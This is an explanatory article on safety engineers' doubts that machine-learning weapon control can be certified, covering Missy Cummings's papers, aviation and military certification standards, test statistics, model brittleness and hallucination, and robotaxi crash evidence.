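# Safety engineers' doubts that machine learning in weapons can be certified

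## What certifying software means, and where learned systems break the method

In safety engineering, certification is a formal finding, made before a system enters service, that evidence shows it meets its stated safety requirements. Airliners and the software that helps fly them need certification, and weapons go through something similar under looser rules. Some safety engineers now argue that nobody can reach such a finding with today's methods for a weapon whose control depends on machine learning. Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Companies and armed forces are meanwhile working to put such software into weapons. The two sides disagree about how well the technology works and about what it would take to know that it works.

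The most prominent of the skeptics is Mary L. (Missy) Cummings, a professor at George Mason University in Virginia, where she directs the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center. She was a US Navy officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999, one of the Navy's first women to fly fighters, and then took a doctorate in systems engineering. Most of the skeptics' case comes from two of her papers. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, calls for a moratorium on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) in the control of any weapon until researchers can model and predict its errors. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) covers machine learning more broadly and opposes banning AI weapons, on the grounds that the same AI runs smart-home devices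 and plans the routes of commercial aircraft.

She has disclosed that the US Office of Naval Research paid for part of both papers, and that she was advising the privacy and civil liberties committee of Palantir, a large military AI company, when NeurIPS accepted the first. It isn't obvious which way either tie would bias her. The Navy is a likely buyer of the weapons she would hold back, and in 2026 she criticised Peter Thiel, one of Palantir's owners, for his views on regulating AI.

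Cummings thinks it is a mistake to treat "AI" as one thing, as much of the public argument does, and she distinguishes rule-based systems from learned ones. In a rule-based (or "symbolic") system, people write down the rules, and an engineer can read them. In a learned (or "connectionist") system, a training algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody writes the resulting rule. Cummings adds that rule-based systems always give the same output for the same input, while neural networks do not. That is too strong as a general claim, because a network with fixed weights can also give exactly the same output each time.

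She says the "vast majority" of AI in weapons today is rule-based, and that serious efforts are under way to introduce learned systems. She gives no count, and an outsider would struggle to make one. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the US Defense Department has disclosed little about which weapons it has examined under its own autonomy policy. If she is right, the skeptics' case applies mostly to weapons that armed forces are about to field, and not to most existing ones.

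### The argument

Assembled from Cummings's papers and from the avionics literature, the case runs like this:

1. Nobody should field a weapon-control system without prior evidence that it meets its safety requirements.
2. For software, certification obtains that evidence by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it.
3. A learned system offers no such trace, and it fails in ways that its developers cannot predict.
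4. No substitute method yet gives equal assurance.
5. Human supervision cannot fill the gap, because weapons act faster than people can check them.

It follows that nobody can at present certify a weapon under learned control.

Few people openly oppose requiring evidence before a system is fielded. Cummings supports the requirement with the history of military drones, which she dates from 1965. They were first deployed in 1995, with the Predator, and she credits the testing in those 30 years with exposing weaknesses that designers then fixed. She says generative AI had no military development period before it reached the market.

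Because US forces keep people in charge of weapon release, skeptics have to explain why human supervision isn't enough. One reason Cummings gives is that operators may not have time to step in. Another is that operators who receive many false reports under time pressure tend to start accepting whatever the machine recommends, a habit known as automation bias. Her example of the time problem is an MQ-9 drone that the US Air Force lost in 2023 after a Russian jet dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and delays kept its remote crew from intervening. Cummings classes drones as rule-based systems, so the incident is evidence about the limits of supervision but doesn't bear on learned systems. She does allow that AI could succeed in a low-uncertainty attack, such as a strike on a building on a sunny day.

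The second and third premises are about method, and to judge them one has to know what the method is.

### How DO-178C works

DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) is the standard for software in civil aircraft. An international committee wrote it, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept compliance with it as proof that airborne software is sound.

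Certification starts with engineers asking what would happen if a software function failed. The answer determines the function's design assurance level (DAL), from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a hypothetical neural network that reads airport signs through a camera, and show that the same network needs different levels depending on the consequences of an error. If it only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, level D is enough. If it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, subject to the pilot's override, it needs level C. On an aircraft that taxis itself, it needs level B or A.

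The level then determines how much the developer has to prove. DO-178C states its demands as objectives. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) counts 43 for verification alone. All seven development objectives apply at levels A to C, four apply at level D and none at level E. Verification objectives drop more steeply at level D, where only three remain across the three tables on checking the design, the code and the adequacy of the tests.

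At the upper levels the developer writes high-level requirements (what the software must do), refines them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, writes the code, and writes tests from the requirements. Links between these provide traceability, which means an auditor can start from a requirement and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that justifies it.

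The developer then checks the tests themselves by measuring which parts of the program they exercised. A part that no requirement-based test reaches indicates either a gap in the tests or code that no requirement calls for. This measure, called structural coverage, has three grades. Statement coverage, required for level C, means that every statement has run. Decision coverage, added at level B, means that every decision has come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which means that tests have shown that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

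### One firing rule, two ways of building it

A simple rule for a weapon might be to fire if the target is locked AND inside the permitted zone AND NOT friendly. These three yes-or-no conditions make eight possible combinations, and MC/DC requires testing four of them.

| Test | Locked | Inside zone | Friendly | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | fire |
| 2 | no | yes | no | hold |
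| 3 | yes | no | no | hold |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | hold |

Each of the last three tests differs from the first in a single condition, and each time the result flips, so every condition has shown that it matters. (For a rule of this shape with n conditions the minimum is n + 1 tests, against 2ⁿ combinations. With ten conditions that is 11 tests in place of 1,024.)

Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes "locked AND (inside the zone OR NOT friendly)". A tester who stops at decision coverage might run only tests 1 and 2, see the right answer both times, and pass the program. Tests 3 and 4 catch the error, because the faulty version fires at a hostile target outside the zone and at a friendly one inside it. Or suppose someone has left in a workshop override that fires the weapon regardless of the other conditions. No test written from the requirements will switch the override on, so the coverage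 report will show a condition that never affected the result, and someone will have to explain why it is in the program.

A neural network doing the same job takes a camera image and returns "fire" or "hold". Its program is short and repetitive. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes them to the next layer. The code contains hardly any decisions, so almost any image runs all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of the aerospace firms Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, likewise says that a single test case can be enough. The developer therefore meets the coverage objective within a second but learns only that the multiplication works. Whether the network can tell a friendly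 truck from a hostile one depends on the weights, which code coverage does not measure. Testing more inputs helps, but it can reach only a tiny fraction of them. The sign reader above takes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, and the number of possible images of that size has more than 118,000 digits.

The comparison slightly favors the rule, because it assumes that the "friendly" condition arrives as a yes or no from a source such as a radio transponder or a human operator. If a learned vision system supplies the answer instead, all four tests still pass, but the weapon is as uncertain as the network that feeds it. A rule-based trigger therefore does not make the weapon a rule-based system for certification purposes.

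The method fails in other places besides coverage. An auditor cannot link individual weights to individual requirements, because a network's behaviour is spread over all its weights. Nor can reviewers check the model for accuracy and consistency by reading it, as they would a written design. Dmitriev and colleagues considered getting round these problems by treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C allows for. That fails too, because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce, which Dmitriev's team judges impossible for a large network.

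They did find a route at level D. The developer writes ordinary requirements for the network as a whole, tests against those, and treats the trained network as the low-level requirements from which programmers write the code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing trace breaks no rule. A similar approach has worked in practice for a small neural network from Collins that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance for it at level D. So at least some learned systems can be certified in aviation. But the route exists because level D omits the objectives that a network cannot meet, and a function that decides when to fire would hardly qualify for level D.

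### The aviation industry's own list of gaps

This diagnosis does not depend on Cummings. In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021, often cited as AIR6988 and ER-022), is subtitled a "statement of concerns". It assessed whether existing standards are compatible with how developers build learned systems.

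The committee's later briefing, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarises the problem in three contrasts. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge written down as requirements and models, whereas machine learning starts from data. People can read and audit conventional designs, but they cannot directly understand the design of a complex learned model. Conventional source code traces to functional requirements, while the low-level design produced by training does not trace directly to any functional need. Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the statement, including gaps in the training data, which can lead to unintended behaviour, and the difficulty of joining a component with statistical error rates to systems that assume fixed behaviour. They report that EASA and the FAA have endorsed the concerns.

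This strongly supports the first half of the third premise, that learned systems offer no trace, because the committee includes manufacturers who would like to sell learned avionics and have no motive to exaggerate the obstacle. They give less support to the second half, about unpredictable failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that a trained model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", because they follow the statistics of the training data, though they accept that unintended behaviour in unusual conditions is hard to catch. The committee's draft standard for learned systems, ED-324/ARP6983, goes no higher than level C.

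### The rules that bind American weapons

DO-178C is a civil standard that armed forces adopt by choice. *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* (2021), a trade-press report in Military Embedded Systems, includes differing accounts from suppliers of how far they do so. Vance Hilderman of the certification firm AFuzion called the standard "almost mandatory" for militaries around the world, while Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills Software said most unmanned aircraft find a way around it. Hilderman also recalled that older military avionics went through very thorough "black box" testing, in which testers knew little about what was inside. A neural network cannot pass a white-box inspection, but testers can run one against targets on a range and count its mistakes. For weapons, then, the second premise describes good modern practice, but armed forces have at times accepted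 less.

The US services assess aircraft using MIL-HDBK-516, a Pentagon handbook of airworthiness criteria. Airworthiness concerns whether an aircraft can fly safely, so a drone could meet the criteria and still pick the wrong target. Military aviation has fewer rules written for learned software than civil aviation does. Capdevila Llompart (2023), in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, a thesis on military aviation, found that work to update the military rules had lagged behind the civil effort, although military uses include identifying targets and integrating weapons.

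The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the American military standard for system safety, covers hazards in general, including those from weapons. Its goal, as AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* quotes it, is acceptable risk within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost, and the hazards engineers must assess include those of AI and autonomous weapons. For software, engineers rate how much control the program has over a hazard and how bad the hazard is, and the two ratings together set a "level of rigour". At the top level, the developer must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Analysing the code of a neural network presents the same problem as before, but this standard differs in allowing a responsible official to accept a risk that engineers have not removed. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*,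 a safety supplement dated May 2026, still uses the scheme and assigns risk acceptance to named authorities.

There has been little guidance specific to machine learning. A speaker at a 2023 event of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, noted that MIL-STD-882E then contained none and was being revised. The Army's aviation and missile safety office certifies equipment through this kind of risk management. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, which announces a talk by one of the office's staff, says that the techniques and criteria need adapting.

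The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, which deals specifically with autonomous weapons, in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), dates from January 2023. It requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, along with realistic testing. Together these must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an adaptive enemy, stay within the time and area its commander intended, and be robust enough to keep failures rare and limited. Developers must apply MIL-STD-882E. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

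That policy does not require developers to trace requirements to code or measure coverage. It does call for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, which, read strictly, would be hard for any large neural network to satisfy, but the word "appropriate" qualifies the demand. The list of duties also treats the AI differently from the rest of the weapon. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements. For the AI, the matching duty is to work out testable requirements for the department's ethical principles, such as reliability and traceability, while the chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on how to test it. The drafters seem to have known that they could not yet specify the learned part as they could the rest.

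Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that testing once had to "ensure" these results and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" in them, which he called a softer requirement. An engineer might call it more realistic, since no test programme can ensure a result. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming missiles or other materiel, and the deputy secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

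On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the military to speed up its adoption of AI. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that, the first fixed revision cycle in the policy's history. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding or shortened testing.

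## Brittleness and non-determinism

Skeptics say engineers cannot foresee how learned systems fail, which would make shorter testing a greater concern. They usually blame this unpredictability on two properties, brittleness and non-determinism. A brittle system tends to fail when conditions differ even slightly from those in its training. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article on military ethics, adds that operators may struggle to notice when a weapon has left the conditions it can handle.

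### The overturned school bus

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay for the magazine Technology and Society, Cummings called learned systems "extremely brittle" and said that engineers do not know how to predict when one will misidentify an object. She reproduced pictures of a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck, each in one normal pose and three unusual ones, with the labels a neural network had given them. The network recognised the objects in their normal poses but mislabelled them in the unusual ones, in one case identifying the fire truck as a fireboat with 98% confidence. Cummings wrote that a bus on its side may be rare in everyday driving, but that such poses are typical of a battlefield.

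*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, on detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic. The classifier recognised the objects from ordinary angles 83% of the time. The researchers then placed each object in front of a virtual camera at random positions and rotations, and the classifier labelled the median object correctly in only 3.09% of the pictures. Turning an object as little as 8 to 10 degrees from a pose it had labelled correctly could cause an error.

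The 3% figure is easy to misread because many of the random positions were so far from the camera that the object looked tiny, and the correct answers clustered at close range. A real camera also does not see trucks in every orientation equally often. A less quoted result is probably worse news for weapon designers. When Alcorn and colleagues added failing poses to the training data, the network still did not recognize other objects of the same kind well, so collecting failures and training on them was not a reliable fix.

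Robustness has improved since then, though unevenly. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025) tested people and AI models on upright and rotated objects, with two possible labels each time, so guessing would score 50%. Five leading vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated objects. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that handles images and text, scored 97.7%, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%.

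Choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among 1,000, as Inception-v3 had to. But the researchers picked nearly half of the rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them. On the remaining rotated images, the best vision network reached 82%. People also did much worse when they had little time. Those who saw a rotated object for 40 milliseconds scored 69.8%, about the same as the networks. A pilot glancing at a target has more time than that, but less than a student with no time limit.

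So a model can be robust to unusual poses, and Cummings's 2019 description of the technology no longer holds in general. Her point about prediction has held up better. Ollikka and colleagues could only speculate about why Gemini succeeded where similar models failed. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports that a vision model called DINOv3 generally beat its rivals across viewpoints, yet was among the worst at recognising coat racks and guitar stands from the most extreme angles, a weakness nobody would have guessed from its average score alone.

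### Four meanings of "non-deterministic"

Engineers who have tried to fit neural networks into aircraft dispute Cummings's claim that a network's outputs vary even when the input stays the same. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues write in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* that a network that does not train during operation is "indeed deterministic". Two of the five authors work for Saab, which makes fighter aircraft. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues agree in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), provided that the code running the network is also deterministic. A glossary from The Air Current, an aviation news service, adds that the hardware must be suitable.

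Part of this dispute is about a word that people use for at least four different things.

Chatbots vary their answers mainly because of random sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can switch sampling off by always taking the most probable option, a setting called temperature zero. An ordinary image classifier doesn't sample, since it outputs the label with the highest score. Sampling is a design choice that need not obstruct certification.

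Hardware can cause variation too. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why language models vary even at temperature zero. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on demand and affects the order of addition. The differences are tiny, but according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) they can change the output when the two top scores are close.

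A weapon that runs a network on its own processor, one image at a time, avoids this problem. Where batches are unavoidable, Thinking Machines Lab shows how to write the arithmetic so that their size makes no difference, at some cost in speed. Developers would still have to fix the versions of the hardware and software, because a different chip may round differently. That is a nuisance, and one that avionics engineers already know how to manage. (A weapon that sent its questions to a shared commercial server would be another matter.)

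Retraining is a more serious source of variation. Changing the training code, the data or the initial weights can produce a network that behaves differently. A single frozen network can still be certified, but updates are expensive because evidence about the old network does not automatically apply to the new one, and armed forces will want an update whenever an enemy changes its equipment. Gariel and colleagues rule out networks that keep learning in service, because they would make decisions with an unverified model.

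The last meaning is unpredictability on new inputs, which obstructs certification more than the others do. A network can give the same wrong answer to the same image every time, even though nobody could have predicted the error. Forsberg and colleagues accept that a static network is deterministic, but say that training cannot cover every possible input, so engineers can obtain only a statistical description of what the network does. Gariel and colleagues warn that outputs can change suddenly between nearly identical images. Repeatability lets engineers replay a failure and study it, but a safety finding also has to cover inputs that nobody has tried yet, and repeatability does not help with those.

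Cummings could therefore drop the claim that outputs vary from run to run and lose very little.

### What a clean test record proves

If engineers can have only a statistical description, the obvious answer is to run a great many tests. The arithmetic of a perfect record shows how far that goes. Suppose a weapon has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

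(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below about 1 in 1,000. If one failure occurs, the second claim needs about 4,700 trials. If the developers respond by retraining, they have a new network and should start counting again from zero.

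In civil aviation the limit is far smaller, usually one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or some 340 years with 1,000 copies of the system running day and night.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains where the figure came from. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of those accidents, which gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all system failures. Later they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic system failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, giving each a limit of one in a billion hours. The figure therefore rests on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. The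 FAA also warns that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Researchers showed decades ago that nobody could verify such a number for software by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, found that the standard statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures seen during debugging, did not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise argued that the requirements for the most critical software often exceed what anyone can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, took a milder view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers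 can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

These papers were about conventional software, so the limits of testing are not unique to machine learning. Aviation compensates for those limits by relying on traceability and inspection under DO-178C, but engineers cannot produce the same evidence for a learned system. They then have to rely on testing for assurance that no one expects it to provide for a conventional autopilot.

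Testing might still be enough for some weapons, because nothing requires a targeting system to meet the failure rate set for airliners. In 2019 Cummings asked that autonomous weapons prove significantly better than people at identifying targets, and people make many mistakes. She cited the American F-15 pilots who shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. If trained crews misidentified one target in 100 (an invented figure), somewhat more than 300 trials without an error would show that a weapon did better, and a test range could handle that many.

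But the trials have to be independent, and they have to resemble combat. Three thousand video frames of one truck on one afternoon amount to little more than a single trial. Resembling combat is harder still, because the enemy helps determine the conditions, while the p in the formula is an average over conditions that the testers chose. A network that fails on one vehicle pose in 1,000 looks 99.9% reliable under random testing. However many random trials the testers add, an enemy who discovers that pose can park every vehicle that way and push the failure rate toward 100% without any change to the weapon.

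The enemy may not need a copy of the weapon's software. Alcorn and colleagues found that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled an older network, AlexNet, but a high figure was likely because almost any random pose in their study caused an error. The later pose experiment gives better evidence. Its five vision networks scored 80.0% on rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised, and 54.2%, barely above guessing, on those it had got wrong. An enemy could therefore look for poses that fool a public network and expect many of them to fool other networks.

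Shared weaknesses also undermine the natural remedy of installing two different networks and acting only when they agree. Butler and Finelli had raised a similar doubt about conventional software, questioning designers' assumption that separately written versions of a program would fail independently.

Engineers of civilian systems can reasonably worry less than weapons engineers about deliberate attempts to fool their systems. Gariel and colleagues set this problem aside for cameras that detect other aircraft, because no adversary can systematically alter large parts of the view in open airspace. An army, however, can change how a vehicle looks to a weapon by painting it, covering it with branches or tipping it on its side.

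### The case against generative AI

The doubts described so far apply to learned systems in general. In a 2025 paper, Cummings singles out generative AI, arguing that it cannot reason reliably under uncertainty and that its hallucinations (answers it has wholly or partly made up) add to the uncertainty. She was responding to plans such as the partnership with OpenAI that the defence company Anduril announced in December 2024 to detect, assess and respond to aerial threats.

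To show what a weapon would need, she sets out four levels of reasoning, each building on the one below. Skill covers automatic control, such as keeping a drone in balanced flight. Rule-based reasoning means following stored procedures, such as staying inside an assigned area and photographing it. Knowledge is needed when no rule fits and the system must plan from imperfect information. Expertise is judgement under the greatest uncertainty. Her example is a factory the United States bombed in Iraq in 1991. A sign in English identified it as a baby milk plant, the Americans said it made biological weapons, and people still argue about who was right.

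Cummings says that drones handle skills and rules well but that none has reached knowledge or expertise, which is why people supervise them remotely. In her view, developers who treat a language model as a plug-in brain wrongly assume it supplies the missing levels. Her four levels are a sensible way to sort tasks, but she gives no test for deciding that a machine has reached one, so they cannot by themselves show that a newer model falls short. The milk factory is also a weak example of human expertise, since the experts who chose the target may have been wrong.

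She then places AI applications on a chart, with safety-criticality on the vertical axis and non-determinism on the horizontal. Robot vacuum cleaners are near the bottom whether they move predictably or at random, because they are too small and slow to hurt anyone badly. She puts generative AI in weapons in the top right corner, which she considers the riskiest, with self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft just below it.

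The vertical axis makes sense, but the horizontal one measures how likely the AI is to give the same answer to the same input, and here the confusion over "non-determinism" causes a real problem. A developer could move a language model to the left-hand side of the chart by setting its temperature to zero and making its arithmetic reproducible, without making it any safer. Cummings mentions that the axis could use quantitative estimates of uncertainty instead, which would work much better.

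Her evidence that generative AI performs badly comes largely from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. She explains that it was the most recent language model with many published papers on its reasoning, not counting preprints. Excluding preprints means the evidence will always be older than the newest models. She cites studies in which GPT-4 planned successfully in roughly 12% of attempts without significant human help, and found routes in 10.3% of attempts, or 14.7% with a visual aid. She also says that generative AI struggles with mathematics.

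The claim about mathematics is now plainly wrong. AI systems have since proved open problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

Spatial reasoning has improved less. *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) tested nine open models that handle images and text. On average, they were 84.2% accurate at telling whether an object had rotated, but 37.1% accurate at judging whether it had turned more or less than 90 degrees. Guessing would score 33.3% on the second task, and people scored 93.3%. Proprietary models did better but followed the same pattern. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) compared 24 models on understanding object orientation and found that the closed commercial ones were better than the open ones but still poor overall. Neither test repeats GPT-4's route-planning tasks, so the old route-planning scores may well be obsolete even though a weakness in spatial reasoning remains.

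Hallucination rates are harder to bring up to date because they depend so heavily on the task. Cummings reports 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% for ChatGPT 4 in legal analysis, and she cites OpenAI's admission of rates between 33% and 79% for its latest models at the time. In one study, a model given documents to consult still had a rate of 27.6% when summarising news and 68.6% when turning data into text. These figures come from particular tests of models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't be taken as the error rate of a current model. False legal citations are also weak evidence of how often a model would mistake a truck for a tank.

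If machine learning became accurate enough that only rare errors remained, being unable to predict them case by case would not alone justify keeping it out of weapons. Engineers cannot say which bolt will crack next either, but they certify aircraft because they know roughly how often bolts crack and under what loads. Cummings accepts that eliminating hallucinations is impossible. She asks only for models of the conditions that make them more likely, so that designers can address those conditions.

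Her argument depends on the claim that nobody has a trustworthy failure rate for the conditions of use. That claim is strong when an enemy picks the conditions, and better benchmark scores do not refute it. But it applies to an ordinary image classifier as much as to a chatbot, so it is not a reason to single out generative AI.

The difficulty of counting failures may be such a reason. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a language model can produce any text or plan, and Cummings points out that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure a hallucination. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, also complains of a lack of robust methods for evaluating the reliability of generative AI, while allowing that it might one day help weapons tell combatants from civilians. The 3/n calculation requires counting trials without a failure,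 which testers cannot do until they agree on what a failure is.

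## Evidence from self-driving car failures

Armed forces rarely publish the failures of their AI, so outsiders cannot count how often it goes wrong. Since 2021, however, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required car companies to report crashes on public roads that involve automated driving. Cummings therefore uses self-driving cars, which also rely on neural networks to recognise objects and can also kill people, as a stand-in for weapons.

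Cummings was a senior safety adviser at NHTSA. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*, a podcast interview from early 2025, she said that her job there was reading the crash reports. She also mentioned occasional paid work for the state of California and legal work for Tesla drivers facing prosecution.

### Four kinds of crash

Her figures come from a study that she published with B. Bauchwitz in 2024. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), an article in a trucking magazine, it covered more than 200 crashes in California between December 2021 and November 2023, all involving the robotaxi companies Cruise, Waymo and Zoox. The two researchers matched federal reports with records from California agencies and sorted the crashes by their main cause. Cummings's 2026 paper gives these results:

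| Category | Share of crashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for an object that isn't there, and the vehicle behind runs into it |
| Unexpected action by others | 33% | A parked driver opens a door into traffic, and the car hits it |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car runs into a pole, a gate or a flooded road |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sees a cyclist but takes a path that the cyclist cannot avoid |

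Cummings says the industry anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes when it designed the cars. If so, 83% of the crashes were of kinds the industry discovered only once the cars were on the road, which would be good evidence that developers cannot foresee how learned systems fail.

The 33% includes crashes that a human driver might not have avoided either. Land Line reports that bad decisions by people, such as running a red light, were the major factor in this category. In a "substantial number" of cases, though, the car failed to drive defensively. For example, some cars detected a vehicle backing out of a driveway but didn't slow down or honk before the collision.

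### Did the cars brake for nothing?

A bigger problem is that in 50% of the self-driving cars' crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. Cummings writes that this is cause for concern because only around 30% of human drivers' crashes are of this kind. She infers that many of the self-driving cars had braked for something imaginary.

Cummings gives a much lower estimate in her 2025 paper. She writes that the exact number is unknown but that false detections have caused twice as many crashes as missed detections, which would make false detections the cause of about 20% of the total. Both papers draw on the 2024 study. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the 50% includes all rear-end hits, while the 20% is what remains after subtracting the 30% that human drivers would have had anyway. Cummings doesn't spell this out, and the word "possible" in the category's name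 is easy to overlook.

Even the 20% figure holds only if false detections explain the whole excess. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021), which Cummings cites for the human figure, suggests that the excess may reflect where the cars were driven. In California reports from 2014 to early 2020, other vehicles ran into the back of self-driving cars 17.2 times per million miles. The rate for cars driven by people was 3.6, but it was 7.6 in business and industrial districts, and Waymo's rate of 10.4 in similar surroundings was not significantly different from that. Cruise had a rate of 43.6 in downtown San Francisco, but Goodall had no data on human drivers in streets as dense.

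Goodall then separated moving cars from stationary ones. On city and business streets, moving self-driving cars had about the same rate as human-driven ones. Stationary ones had a rate of 8.9, against 1.8 for people in business districts. He concluded that if the cars were contributing to these crashes, the likely reason was when and where they stopped, and not how hard they braked. Self-driving cars make full stops at stop signs and before turning right on a red light, which the driver behind may not expect. (A car that braked for a phantom and came to rest before the impact would also count as stationary, so his result doesn't rule out false detections.)

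A car may also brake hard for a good reason. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a study of San Francisco, gives the example of a car that is rear-ended after stopping for a pedestrian who moved unexpectedly.

Shares of crashes are a poor guide, because the share of one kind rises when a car avoids the others. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that two-vehicle crashes in which the other vehicle hit the car from behind made up 20% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes (13 of 64), but only 11% of human drivers'. Per mile, however, Waymo had 40% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. The confidence interval runs from 65% fewer to 3% more, so the difference could be due to chance, but a fleet that regularly braked for no reason ought to have a higher rate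 than human drivers.

Phantom braking does happen. NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and unexpectedly, and a motorcyclist ran into each of them. Zoox and Cruise have not published the mileage needed for the same comparison as Waymo's, and their cars may well brake this way more often. Still, the 50% figure does not establish a hallucination rate for cars or for weapons.

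### The woman under the Cruise car

Individual crashes reveal more about how these systems fail. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Cummings, who also published a root cause analysis of the crash with colleagues, describes what the robotaxi did:

1. Its software predicted a collision at least seven seconds ahead, but the car sped up and did not sound its horn.
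2. It detected the woman correctly and made an emergency stop, but still hit her, and she fell underneath.
3. It had no sensors that could detect a person beneath it. Its accelerometers had registered an impact just after a camera detected her, but the software did not infer where she was.
4. It moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

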